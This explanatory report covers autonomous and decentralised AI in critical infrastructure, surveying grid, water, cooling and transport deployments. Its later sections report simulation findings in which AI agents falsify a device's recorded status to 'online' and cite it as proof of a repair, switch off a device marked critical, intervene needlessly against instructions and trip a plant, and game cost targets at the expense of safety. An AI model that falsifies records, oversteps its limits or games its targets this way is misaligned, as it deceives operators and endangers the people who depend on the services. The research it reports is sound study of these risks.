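# Autonomous AI in critical infrastructure and decentralised AI: risks and governance

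## What are autonomous operation and decentralised AI?

Critical infrastructure means the services whose failure would seriously harm a society, such as electricity, water, transport, communications and payments. Autonomous operation of such a service means that an AI system chooses actions and carries them out without a person approving each one. Decentralised AI, a separate development, is trained, run or controlled by several parties, none of whom can direct or stop the whole system. Autonomous operation is mainly the work of control-room engineers, while decentralised AI comes mainly from start-ups and open-source programmers. Both weaken the safeguard of having a known party who can see what an AI system is doing and stop it.

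### One reading through a water works

The physical side of these services depends on operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control equipment, as opposed to office computing. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists sixteen critical sectors, from dams and chemical plants to hospitals and banks. All of them use OT, according to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). People who work around OT do not always recognise it. *Assessing if a Water & Wastewater System has Operational Technology* (2024), from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), helps water utilities find out whether they have any.

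A control loop consists of a sensor, a controller and an actuator. In *Towards 'Verifying' a Water Treatment System*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2017) describe how these work together at the first tank of the Secure Water Treatment testbed, a small working copy of a modern treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The testbed produces up to five gallons (19 litres) of clean water a minute in six stages. An ultrasonic sensor measures the water level in the tank and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that runs the same program repeatedly. On each pass, the PLC compares the latest readings with limits that engineers have written into the program. It then sends commands to the actuators, the devices that move things, which here are a motorised valve that lets water in and a pump that sends it on. If the level rises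 past a threshold, the PLC can close the valve. NIST notes that control loops repeat at intervals ranging from milliseconds to minutes.

No person has acted so far. The reading also goes to the supervisory control and data acquisition system (SCADA), the software a control room uses to monitor and control the plant. The operator sees the level on a screen, and a database called the historian stores it. Instead of adjusting the valve directly, the operator can change the set point, which is the controller's target. *A Cyber-Twin Based Honeypot for Gathering Threat Intelligence* (2025) describes a plant of the same design in which engineers can also load a new program into any PLC from the control-room workstation.

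A control system also needs a way to respond when the loop fails. Wang and colleagues give 500 to 1,100 millimetres as the operating range of the first tank. *Finding Causally Different Tests for an Industrial Control System* (Poskitt, Chen and colleagues, 2023) puts the lower danger mark at 250 millimetres, below which the pumps may be damaged. When readings are about to breach the safety limits, the testbed can run a fixed shutdown sequence, which engineers call a trip, and then wait for technicians to inspect it. Many of the testbed's safety checks run on the same PLCs that control the process. Chemical works, refineries and nuclear plants typically have a safety instrumented system, whose only job is to bring the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a preset limit. Designers often keep this system independent of the ordinary controls so that a fault in those controls cannot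 disable it, although NIST observes that some newer products let the two communicate.

Engineers commonly arrange all this equipment in layers, following the Purdue model. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by CISA and eight other agencies, uses the model to show where AI might fit.

| Level | What sits there | In a water works | Typical place for AI |
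|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices | Level sensor, inlet valve, pump | Source of data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers | The PLC for each stage | Small pre-trained models, for instance to spot anomalies |
| 2 | Local supervision | SCADA workstation, operator's screen | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision | Historian | Maintenance forecasts, advice to operators |
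| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Purchasing, planning, billing | Language models and AI agents |

The consequences of a wrong output depend heavily on the level. An error at Level 1 can move a valve, while an error at Level 4 may end up in a report.

### Fixed rules, learned controllers and agents

Critical infrastructure has long used automation. FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently doing what a person used to do. By that definition, the PLC at the water tank qualifies. The water utility of Albuquerque, New Mexico, has nearly 60 wells and nearly 50 pump stations on its SCADA system. According to WaterWorld's *Optimizing Operations*, the system allows virtually "hands-free" operation unless there is an alarm.

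Regulators already set conditions for unattended operation. A board of US states around the Great Lakes and the upper Mississippi adopted its *Policy Statement on Automated/Unattended Operation of Surface Water Treatment Plants* in 1997. The 2012 revision requires a plant to shut down automatically on every major alarm and prohibits it from restarting automatically. A certified operator must be on standby at all times, within reasonable reach of the plant, and must visit at least once a day. Staff must be able to operate all the treatment equipment manually, and the plant must store enough treated water to cover an interruption. The board has since issued a 2022 edition of its standards, which the Minnesota Department of Health's *10 States Standards* page lists as current. The Illinois Pollution Control Board's *Section 604.125 Automatic Equipment* similarly allows equipment to stop treatment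 automatically provided that restarting is manual, with an exception for groundwater plants whose treatment steps are closed to contamination.

All of that assumes a controller that follows fixed rules. The PLCs at each stage of the Singapore testbed run a few hundred lines of code, and an engineer can read that code to work out which readings lead to which commands. Even so, the behaviour of the whole system can be hard to predict. Wang and colleagues report that experts from Singapore's public utility board spent months trying to model the testbed by hand and failed, because tanks, valves and chemical reactions interact in too many ways.

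Developers train a learned controller on data, or by trial and error in a simulator. The relation between readings and commands is stored in many numerical parameters rather than in rules that people can read. The controller can capture relations that nobody could write down, but it can lose accuracy when the plant changes and the readings no longer resemble the training data, which engineers call drift. CISA warns that staff may also find the controller's errors difficult to diagnose.

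An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, accounts or other software. The model is now usually a large language model, so the agent can read a work order or an email as easily as a tank level. Developers also tend to build some randomness into language models, so the same input can produce different outputs. An agent told to cut overnight pumping costs might look up electricity prices, query the historian, draft new set points and send them to the PLCs. It may need a person's approval for that last step. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous.

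### The steps of autonomy

Scales of autonomy go back to the ten levels that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up for the remote control of undersea equipment. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces their history from there through self-driving cars to AI agents. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) considers which functions of a system to automate, as well as how far to automate each. It separates gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A plant may fully automate the first two and barely automate the last.

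For infrastructure, four steps cover most of what matters. Suppose an AI system predicts that the raw-water tank will overflow in ten minutes.

1. **Advice.** The system recommends closing the inlet valve, and the operator closes it or decides not to.
2. **Action after approval.** The system prepares the command and sends it only when the operator confirms.
3. **Action unless vetoed.** The system announces the command and sends it after, say, sixty seconds if nobody objects.
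4. **Action without review.** The system closes the valve, and the operator finds out from the screen or the log.

The important distinction is between approval and veto. If the operator has left the room, the valve stays open under advice and approval but closes under the other two arrangements. The term "advisory system" covers advice and approval, because a person still has to take or accept each action. Autonomous operation begins with veto, where the system acts unless a person objects.

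A person can veto an AI's decision only if there is time to do so. CISA advises caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. Many control loops run too fast for a person to approve or veto anything, which is one reason engineers automated them. A utility that wants a person to confirm each decision therefore has to use the AI at a higher level of the control system, where it proposes a new set point every half hour or so, and leave the PLC to control the valve.

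Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers can choose a system's autonomy separately from its capability. They rank agents by the user's role, which may be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or, at the highest level of autonomy, observer. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it, which depends partly on the tools a system has. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day without supervision has low agency and high autonomy. A PLC has a similar profile on their account. A powerful model that has access to every pump in a city but must ask before each command has high agency and low autonomy.

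Feng and colleagues concede that capability can influence autonomy, and a utility that has received good advice from a system for a year will presumably be tempted to stop checking it. Distinguishing the two is still useful for policy, since a regulator can limit what a system does alone without limiting its capability. The limit can also vary with the action. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, the agent contacts an approver only in risky situations specified beforehand, so a waterworks could let an AI adjust pump schedules freely but require approval for any change to the chlorine dose.

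### Four meanings of "decentralised"

People call an AI system decentralised because of who trains the model, who holds and runs it, who owns the agents that use it, or who can change or stop the system. These criteria are independent of one another, and treating them as one causes a good deal of confusion.

Suppose one company trains a model in its own data centre and publishes the weights (the model's numerical parameters) so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Three hundred water utilities each run a copy on their own servers. The utilities and their contractors use the model to build agents that schedule pumps and negotiate the price of night-time power with electricity suppliers' agents.

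Training here is fully centralised, because a single company did all of it. Holding and running the model are spread over three hundred utilities, and ownership of the agents is spread more widely, because contractors and electricity suppliers have their own too. Control is also divided, since each utility can switch off or modify its own copy but nobody can switch off or correct all of them. If the company later finds a dangerous flaw, it can publish a repaired version but cannot make anyone install it. If the company had instead kept the weights to itself and sold access over the internet, the same utilities could own the same agents, but the company could withdraw the model from all of them in an afternoon.

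Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) write in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that policy discussions often conflate these two ways of training a model. In distributed training, one organisation trains a model across several sites that it controls. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 this way. The motive is largely electricity, because by mid-2025 the largest training runs needed well over 100 megawatts, which is hard to obtain in one place. In decentralised training, the machines belong to many independent owners and usually communicate over the ordinary internet. INTELLECT-1, a model of about 10 billion parameters, was trained this way on processors on different continents that synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Both methods draw on the same advances in training with little communication between machines. They differ greatly for a regulator, because only distributed training has a central organisation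 that can halt the run.

Kryś and colleagues define decentralised training as training without a central coordinator, but acknowledge that no training protocol had fully achieved this as of July 2025. Most networks still had either a server that merged the results or an organisation that assigned the work. It is safer to use "decentralised" to describe who owns the machines, and to ask separately in each case who could stop the training run.

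### Why the two developments belong together

Regulation usually relies on an identifiable operator, a visible facility and time to intervene. The Great Lakes policy on unattended water plants relies on all three. It places duties on a certified operator, applies to buildings that an inspector can visit, and bans automatic restarts, which gives someone time to examine the problem before the water flows again. Proposals for governing advanced AI have relied on similar conditions, since large data centres are easy to detect and only a few companies own them.

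Autonomous operation reduces the time people have to catch mistakes, because a controller that acts without review can change what flows through the pipes before anyone has seen the error. The plant still has a known location and the utility still holds a licence, but responsibility is harder to assign because the person on duty may not have chosen the action, or even known about it.

Decentralised AI has no central operator or facility. Kryś and colleagues warn that in a true peer-to-peer network, where machines coordinate directly with one another, there might be "no obvious point of accountability or intervention". They do not think that publishing a model's weights is enough to create this problem. Running a powerful model at large scale still takes specialised hardware, typically in clusters that most people cannot afford and that governments can find.

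Autonomous operation and decentralisation can together weaken human control, as in the imagined pump-scheduling example. Each of the three hundred water works would still have an operator on site. But if the agents act without review and their shared model has a flaw, each operator may have only minutes to notice it, and the company that trained the model cannot withdraw it from the other works.

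## Where does AI already run infrastructure?

None of the large electricity grid operators in this survey lets AI operate its grid. As of late 2026, their AI systems forecast, check paperwork and sort alarms, and people take any action that follows. AI does act without review in some narrower settings, including data-centre cooling and driverless taxis. Product announcements don't reliably show which systems act on their own, because vendors also use "autonomous" and "agentic" for software that only writes a report. It helps to check what each system takes in, what it produces and who acts on the result.

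### Electricity control rooms

The best-documented case of daily use is at the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid and oversees reliability across much of the western United States. Power companies need its clearance before they take a generator or a line out of service, which engineers call an outage even when nobody loses power. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* reports more than 500 new generator requests and 200 transmission requests a day, with about 3,000 outages active at any time. Reviewing one day's outages takes analysts around 40 hours.

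Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* describes how CAISO staff tested four AI agents one at a time in July 2025 because AI can "hallucinate", or produce false output that looks right. The vendor, OATI, had trained the underlying models on CAISO's past outages, internal dictionaries and operating procedures. The agents were in production by the time CAISO presented the work at a 2026 engineering conference in Montreal.

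One agent reads the next day's requests each night, compares them with past outages, checks their effect on the grid model and the market, and writes a report that flags anomalies. Another answers questions about operating procedures and cites the relevant passages. A third watches critical outages and alerts staff when conditions change. Khuhro also lists "autonomous agents", which combine these functions and start when an event triggers them. They are autonomous in that they decide when to run an analysis. The system as a whole is advisory, because a human reviewer still makes the final decision on the outage.

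The agents process more than 500 requests in under eight minutes, and looking up a procedure now takes seconds rather than minutes. Khuhro, a senior vice-president at OATI, relayed these figures from CAISO. He gives no rate for false flags or missed conflicts, so the system's accuracy is unknown. When someone in the audience asked how to test for missed events, the panel sensibly recommended comparing the AI with older methods and keeping people involved.

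The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, uses machine learning mainly to forecast. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes one tool that predicts how much energy the state's batteries will hold and another that predicts the demand of large, flexible customers. Both use real-time operating data and update every hour. They forecast the next two hours in five-minute steps, and the next day and week in hourly steps. The main forecast averages several models, with a separate neural network for some extreme weather. Staff view the results in an internal web tool and use them to look for problems.

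ERCOT was also developing a tool to find errors in market prices. Its existing rule-based checks were slow, and some errors could go unnoticed for more than six months. Most errors came from bad input data in the program that decides which generators should run and at what output. A dispatch program like this one acts on its inputs without anyone approving each number, so a learned forecast labelled "advisory" can still affect power stations without review if an operator feeds it directly into the program. ERCOT's two forecasting tools feed an analysis screen instead, so a person stands between the forecasts and the dispatch program.

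PJM, which operates the grid across a large area of the eastern United States, uses AI to review applications to connect new power stations. Its HyperQ tool, built with Google's Tapestry project, flags possible deficiencies, such as weak proof that a developer controls the site, and staff then follow up. Khan (2026), PJM's chief strategy officer, writes in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* that "we're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid", but sees room for AI in forecasting, outage planning and operator training.

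Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) aims to bring AI into dispatch, the process of telling power stations, wind farms and batteries how much to produce, through its Volta programme. NESO's *The Volta programme* presents the Grand Optimiser, a joint project with Tapestry, as the centre of this work. The project's deliverables are a design for how several optimisation programs will work together, a system architecture, a development roadmap and a mock-up of the interface, none of which can dispatch a power station. NESO expects lower costs for balancing supply and demand but does not report a measured saving.

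Several research laboratories have built assistants for grid operators. An operator using Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* types a request in ordinary language, and a language model chooses which studies to run. One agent schedules generation, while another uses weather forecasts to simulate a hurricane and find equipment that might fail. Established engineering software does the calculations. The language model then explains the results and recommends a response, and the operator decides what to do. Argonne's researchers tested GridMind on standard grid models with several language models and report consistently correct results. They have not yet shown how it performs with incomplete data in a live control room.

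Alarm assistants help operators work out which alarms matter when a single fault sets off many. EPRI (2026), the US electricity industry's research institute, has demonstrated aLLarMa, a tool that takes alarm records, network data and an operator's question. It returns a table, a diagram and a written explanation, and the 2026 version adds basic suggested actions. EPRI keeps the operating data separate from the language model and says that this design eliminates hallucinations, but its early online demonstration covers only one substation, which is too little to establish that claim. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* presents a similar tool from the National Laboratory of the Rockies, called SEA-IT, which runs on local computers. Both tools leave the switching to the operator.

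EPRI gives its agents more freedom in planning studies. An engineer first approves the scope of work for a system called Raphson. It can then run simulations in a loop, correct simple modelling errors and continue from its saved notes. Raphson may work for a long time without supervision, but its mistakes end up in a draft study, where an engineer can catch them.

An experiment in China came closer to direct control. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation and Control* (Diao, Shi et al., 2020) describes a prototype in State Grid's control centre in Jiangsu province. It exchanged data with the centre's energy management system every five minutes. Each time, it took less than a second to calculate adjustments to keep voltages within limits and reduce transmission losses. The researchers tested it on snapshots of the real grid. Such tests show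 that a learned controller can find good settings quickly, but they are much weaker evidence than months of unattended operation would be.

### Where AI acts without review

In data-centre cooling, AI has gone from advising operators to controlling equipment. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings to operators. Carrying out the recommendations took the operators too much effort, so by 2018 the companies had let the AI change the settings itself at several data centres. Every five minutes, it reads thousands of sensors, predicts how different settings would affect energy use and picks the most efficient combination that meets the safety constraints. The local control system checks each command before applying it. Operators can switch the AI off at any time and return to conventional rules.

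Google reported average energy savings of about 30%. Later trials in other buildings found smaller savings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) reports savings of about 9% and 13% at two live sites. These figures are hard to compare because savings depend on how well the previous controller worked. Cooling is also unusually well suited to autonomous control because temperatures usually change slowly, sensors measure the result directly, and a conventional controller is ready to take over.

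Tesla's Autobidder software automatically submits bids in electricity markets for large batteries, including the Hornsdale battery in South Australia. These batteries earn money by charging when electricity is cheap and discharging when it is expensive, and by selling services that quickly stabilise the grid. People set the software's limits and commercial strategy, but they don't approve each bid. The engineering firm Aurecon has studied how the Hornsdale battery affected prices and grid stability. Its findings mostly concern the value of having a fast battery, so they provide little evidence of how much the software adds.

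The transport evidence is stronger. Waymo runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat in several US cities. Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared the company's crash record over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers on similar roads, and found about 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. Waymo's own researchers led the study, and the exact percentage is uncertain because serious crashes are rare. A car can request guidance from remote staff when a scene is confusing, but it does the driving and has to handle an emergency by itself.

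Driverless operation doesn't always involve a learned controller. The mining company Rio Tinto has run driverless ore trains across Western Australia since 2019, on a private railway with automatic train control. The trains show that a company can remove the driver from heavy equipment, but they are poor evidence about learned controllers, because a railway has fixed routes and its signalling rules can cover most of the decisions.

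| System | Sector | Step of autonomy | What a person can still veto | Date and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISO outage agents | Electricity | Advice | Every outage decision | In production, 2026 |
| ERCOT battery and demand forecasts | Electricity | Advice | Any action based on a forecast | In use, August 2025 |
| PJM HyperQ | Electricity | Advice | Every finding about an application | In use, October 2026 |
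| NESO Grand Optimiser | Electricity | None yet | Not applicable | Design project |
| Argonne GridMind | Electricity | Advice | Every recommendation | Tested on grid models |
| EPRI aLLarMa | Electricity | Advice | Every suggested action | Demonstration, March 2026 |
| Jiangsu voltage controller | Electricity | Proposed actions | Live use without review not shown | Prototype, 2020 |
| Google cooling control | Data centres | Action without review | The AI's control as a whole, at any time | In use from 2018 |
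| Tesla Autobidder at Hornsdale | Battery storage | Action without review | Limits and strategy, but not each bid | Commercial use |
| Waymo taxis | Road transport | Action without review | The trip, but not each manoeuvre | 56.7 million miles by January 2025 |

In the last three cases, people supervise the operation as a whole and leave individual actions to the software. The damage from one bad action is also fairly local. A cooling fault can shut down a data centre and a taxi can kill someone, but neither is likely to black out a region.

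### Why grid control has stayed mostly advisory

Much of the power grid already runs automatically on fixed rules. Protective relays disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second, and control software adjusts the output of power stations every few seconds to match demand. Operators make the remaining decisions, such as whether to postpone a repair before a storm. The circumstances of these decisions vary, and operators often have minutes or hours to think. An AI system that took over these decisions would save some time, but a serious mistake could cause a blackout.

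The tolerance for error is therefore small. *Artificial Intelligence* (Dziho, 2026), a presentation for the body that monitors grid reliability in Texas, describes a simple model trained to identify points on a test network that were at risk of abnormal voltage. The model was right 84% of the time, but it missed five of the 21 points at risk and raised two false alarms. Dziho built it for teaching, from a single snapshot of a small network, so a utility could surely do better. Still, the example shows why the same model can be useful as an extra check but unacceptable as a controller. An operator who already watches for voltage problems loses little when the model misses one, but if the model is in charge, nobody corrects the voltage at the five points it missed.

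Data are another obstacle. Machine learning works best when data are plentiful and clean, which Dziho says is "almost never the case". ERCOT describes much of its own data as incomplete, inconsistent and hard to access. It also has few staff who can build machine learning models, and security standards limit its use of cloud computing. ERCOT attributes slow adoption partly to the difficulty of explaining a model's decisions to the engineers who must rely on them.

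A February 2026 post on the trade site Energy Central argues that an AI agent should never control the main power grid, because nobody can fully audit a large language model or be certain of having fixed a fault in it. The argument has some force against giving a language model direct access to switches, but less against using a small learned controller that can only choose settings within tested limits. Human operators cannot be fully audited either, although they have training, certification and a legal duty that a model lacks.

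Tools such as GridMind partly address the objection by leaving the calculations to trusted software. According to Khuhro, agents can also test their own recommendations by rerunning a conventional study of what would happen if equipment failed. This catches wrong numbers but doesn't reveal when an agent has failed to run a study it should have, which is one reason to keep an experienced operator involved.

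Official opinion has been fairly steady in treating AI as support for the people who run the grid. *AI in Power Systems* (2024), from ISON, an international network of grid operators, discusses AI as decision support for planning and operations. In November 2024 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which develops mandatory reliability standards for the continent's grid, published a white paper that also treated AI and machine learning in real-time operations as an aid to operators. In March 2026 Dziho rated AI a moderate risk for the Texas grid and called it a tool rather than a replacement for engineers or operators.

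NERC has since concentrated on attacks on AI tools and on the electricity that AI consumes. *CIP Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026) reports a NERC survey of security risks with 88 responses. Attacks on AI tools ranked 18th of 21 risks, well below supply-chain problems and ransomware. The low ranking may reflect how few AI tools have any control over the grid today. The roadmap's recommendations for new standards and guidance cover areas such as remote access, encryption and cloud services, but none are specific to AI that operates equipment.

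### What pushes towards autonomy

A growing number of devices on the grid, including home batteries, rooftop solar panels and electric cars, can supply power or change their demand, often without the grid operator seeing them directly. ERCOT has suggested using machine learning to detect small generators from the dip in a substation's load when prices rise. Martucci (2026), in *California orders utilities to develop joint DER orchestration framework*, reports an October order requiring the state's three big private utilities to plan together how to coordinate these devices. Human operators could not approve instructions to a million batteries one by one, so software will have to send them, although it could follow fixed rules.

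Grid events are also getting faster. Large data centres can cut their demand or make it swing within seconds. In May 2026 NERC issued a voluntary guideline on these loads. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects* (2026) notes that such changes leave operators little or no room to respond, and Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline* describes the same problem. Such speed is a reason to automate, but a simple rule limiting how fast a data centre may disconnect might work better than a learned controller. The case for AI is stronger where a response must be both fast and complicated, as when thousands of batteries have to share a correction without overloading local lines.

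A lack of experienced staff also gives utilities a reason to adopt AI. Khuhro reports that operators face more data and more scenarios, often with less experience of unusual conditions than their predecessors had. An assistant that finds the right procedure in seconds is valuable to a new operator. But new operators are also less likely to recognise bad advice, so a utility that buys AI because it lacks experienced staff may have few people able to check it.

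Cost is another reason to use AI. NESO hopes better dispatch will make the British grid cheaper to balance, and CAISO wants analysts to spend fewer hours on routine reviews. Review itself becomes expensive as systems improve, and Google gave its cooling system control for a similar reason. Analysts who handle 700 outage requests a day could eventually let software decide the routine ones. A cautious first step would be to let software approve low-risk requests and send the rest to a person.

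For now, the bulk grid's good record weakens the case for rapid change. NERC found that the grid performed reliably in 2025, but warned that new risks are reducing the margin for error (American Public Power Association, 2026). Autonomy seems more likely to spread first among batteries, buildings and companies that manage many small devices, because operators there have strong commercial reasons to automate and each device can do only limited damage.

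Small systems could have a much larger effect together than individually. NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026) finds that most of the operational technology behind generation, transmission and balancing now falls outside the stricter tiers of NERC's security standards, and that the grid increasingly depends on small systems and third-party operators. A company that manages 50,000 home batteries could let a machine-learning controller run them all while the regional control room continued to use AI only for advice.

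## What goes wrong when AI is left to operate a plant or grid?

An AI controller can endanger a plant even if nobody attacks it and its software runs as written. It may meet conditions that its training data did not cover, act on a false reading, or pursue a target that leaves out something the operator cares about. Few plant or grid operators let AI act alone, so most of the evidence comes from simulators. The consultancy Gartner forecast in February 2026 that misconfigured AI would shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028, but CybersecAsia notes that the forecast came in a press release without a full method.

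### Conditions outside the training data

A learned controller's commands are usually sensible when new readings resemble its training data. When they do not, the controller still issues commands, but no past case supports them. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) distinguish errors of omission, where a system fails to act when it should, from errors of commission, where it acts wrongly. They argue that AI is especially prone to both in a crisis, because crises often go beyond anything its designers modelled.

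Dangerous conditions are rare, so the grid records used to train an AI contain thousands of ordinary evenings for every evening when two major lines failed. Developers can add simulated emergencies to the training data, but they can only simulate the kinds they think of.

Even tests of rare events can miss some of the most serious ones. *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (2026) describes a test that disconnected 20 heavily loaded lines and the 20 largest generators from a simulated grid, one at a time. The controller held the grid's frequency steady in all 20 generator tests. But 19 of the 20 line tests gave no result, because the simulated voltage began to collapse and the program that calculates power flows could not find a solution. The paper attributes this to the program rather than the controller. Even if this is right, the tests don't show how the controller handles the loss of those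 lines. The controller's safety layer also intervened about 1% of the time at normal and high demand but far more often at low demand, which suggests that a controller can have weak spots outside emergencies too.

Average scores can hide such weak spots. Subrahmanyam and Choudhary (2026), in *FLARE*, asked five small open-weight language models to restore power after faults on simulated local grids. An agent could request reports, inspect equipment, and open or close switches. The researchers ran each model on 800 cases, with five levels of information quality. They scored each attempt by its "regret", which compares the cost of the outage under the agent with two reference costs:

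regret = (agent's cost − best known cost) / (cost of doing nothing − best known cost)

A regret score of 0 means the agent's plan was as good as the best known plan, and a score of 1 means it was no better than leaving everything alone. Every model had a median of 0, so at least half of its attempts matched the best known plan. The averages were also low, from 0.08 to 0.15. But in the worst 5% of attempts, regret was at least 0.81 for the best model and reached 1 for two others. A utility that looked only at typical performance would miss these failures.

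### Drift and false readings

A controller can also get worse while its software stays the same. Suppose an AI system schedules the pumps at a waterworks, and one pump slowly wears out. The same command now moves less water, but the model still predicts the old flow. Each morning the tank is slightly lower than expected, though never low enough to set off an alarm. The problem becomes visible only on a hot day, when demand is high and the tank runs short. Retraining the model on recent data would make its predictions accurate again, but it could also hide the wear from maintenance staff, because the model would treat the weak pump's output as normal.

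A faulty sensor has a similar effect even if the plant has not changed. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulated a plant that makes acetone in a reactor and purifies it in a distillation column. In one scenario, the reactor's pressure sensor read too low, and the ordinary controls acted on the false reading. With no intervention, the plant shut down about three hours later because too much liquid had collected at the bottom of the column. An operator looking at the column would have had little reason to suspect a pressure sensor on the reactor.

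In a separate test of the same fault, a statistical monitor detected within a minute that the readings were no longer consistent with each other. Finding the cause was harder, because a biased pressure sensor and a blocked vent look alike at first. An agent that guesses wrong may try to repair healthy equipment while still relying on the biased sensor.

Some false readings do little harm. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing* (Saad Saoud, 2026) simulated a building that increases ventilation when carbon dioxide reaches 1,000 parts per million. It compared a controller using a drifting sensor with one given the true level. They disagreed on 2.6% of decisions with normal drift and 7% with eight times as much, yet air quality, energy use and comfort barely changed. Most disagreements presumably arose near the threshold, where a little more or less ventilation hardly matters, and unnecessary boosts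 were about as common as missed ones. Smoothing the readings, a common remedy, more than doubled the disagreement at normal drift without improving the outcome. A building also responds slowly and tolerates small errors, whereas a reactor close to its pressure limit may not.

In the power-restoration experiment, poor data affected some language models more than others. Llama 3.1-8B's average regret rose from 0.065 with complete information to 0.158 with the sparsest and least reliable reports, while Qwen 2.5-7B's rose only from 0.060 to 0.089. With noisy data, an idealised version of the conventional method for restoring power scored 0.054, better than any language model. The models were small and are no longer recent, so stronger ones might close the gap.

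### Targets that leave something out

An AI system may do exactly what its target specifies and still produce a bad result. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming, which *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. Suppose a water utility tells an AI to minimise its electricity bill while keeping the tank above a minimum level. The cheapest schedule may run the tank down to that minimum every evening and refill it with cheap power at night. This meets the target but leaves little water for fighting an evening fire, because the utility left firefighting out of the target.

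Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators*, had nine language models manage simulated homes before, during and after a power cut. Each home could draw on an electric car's battery, and the agents had to keep critical devices running without draining it. The researchers then used a program to rewrite the agents' instructions, hoping to improve their performance. With the new instructions, six of the nine models saved more of the battery but supplied less of the power that critical devices needed, a trade-off that a household with a breathing machine would probably reject. For Qwen3.8-27B, otherwise one of the best performers, the charge left rose from 20% to 28%, while the share of critical demand it met fell from 84% to 62%.

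An AI can also fail to act when designers don't show it how far the plant is from its target. In *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, Alhazmi (2026) put language models in charge of the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that control engineers have used as a test case since the 1990s. In one scenario, the plant had to lower the share of one product from 54% to 40%. The model received a summary that showed how close each safety limit was, but gave the product target only as a raw number next to the measurement. It did nothing, and the product stayed 13.6 percentage points off target in all three runs. When Alhazmi added the gap between target and measurement to the summary, the same model with the same instructions reduced the error to 0.2 points.

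### Acting when it would be better to wait or stop

Alhazmi's main experiment shows how an AI can cause trouble by doing too much. Ordinary controllers ran the plant's valves, while a language model above them could change set points, switch on further control loops, start approved procedures or order a shutdown. Software checked every proposed action against fixed limits. For most actions it also simulated the next six hours, using perfect knowledge of the plant's condition that no real control room would have. Alhazmi ran 13 scenarios three times each with four model configurations, for 156 runs in all.

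The models prevented most of the trips that the basic controls could not. With the basic controls alone, there were trips in 15 of 39 runs, compared with three of 156 when a model supervised them. But in 60 of the 156 runs, the basic controls could handle the situation, so the right response was to do nothing. The models intervened in 40 of those 60 runs, even though their instructions called for restraint and a forecast showed what would happen if they waited.

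All but one of those 40 interventions were merely unnecessary. In the other, the feed to the reactor was varying but the pressure remained close to normal. GLM-5.2 diagnosed a compound fault and took five actions in under six hours, including cutting production and changing several set points. The changes made liquid surge between connected vessels until one of them ran too low and the plant tripped. Every action had passed the safety check because the software judged each one separately over six hours, while the damage came from the whole sequence and took longer to develop.

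A full set of conventional controls, tuned for this plant, had no trips or needless interventions and made more product than any of the language models. The models were much better than a simple rule table at naming the cause of a disturbance. The main model's final diagnosis was right in 26 of 39 runs, compared with three for the rules. On this evidence, a plant with good conventional controls would gain more from a language model that helps diagnose faults than from one that changes set points.

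The acetone plant gives more reason to let agents act, because 18 of 20 fault scenarios shut it down when no agent was used. With three of the four language models, that number fell to between five and eight in most set-ups, largely because the agents started a spare pump when one failed. But when a drum leaked, one unchecked agent lowered the drum's target level, which drew out even more liquid. The plant stopped after about 23 minutes, half the time it would have taken with no agent. Giving the models more information about the process did not reliably prevent such mistakes.

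Those results also depend on a generous setup, in which Vyas and Mercangöz paused the simulated plant while the agent worked. Average decision times ranged from eight seconds to nearly seven minutes, and the fastest fault stopped the plant in about seven minutes. On a real site, a slow agent might therefore finish its analysis just as the plant shut down.

Other agents worked around problems they should have reported. In one simulated home, a television plug did not reconnect after the power cut. GPT-5-mini sent a message that changed the plug's recorded status to "online", then used that status as evidence that the repair had worked. The same shortcut with a medical device or a water-quality sensor would hide a dangerous fault from everyone who relied on the record. Another model switched off a refrigerator that its instructions marked as critical.

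Agents may also keep proposing actions that the equipment cannot safely carry out. In the power-restoration experiment, a separate program blocked 15,706 switching actions. Subrahmanyam and Choudhary replayed them and found that 96.4% would have broken a physical limit, most often by overloading equipment. The blocking program, not the language models, prevented any unsafe action from taking effect in the simulation.

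### Failures that look like success

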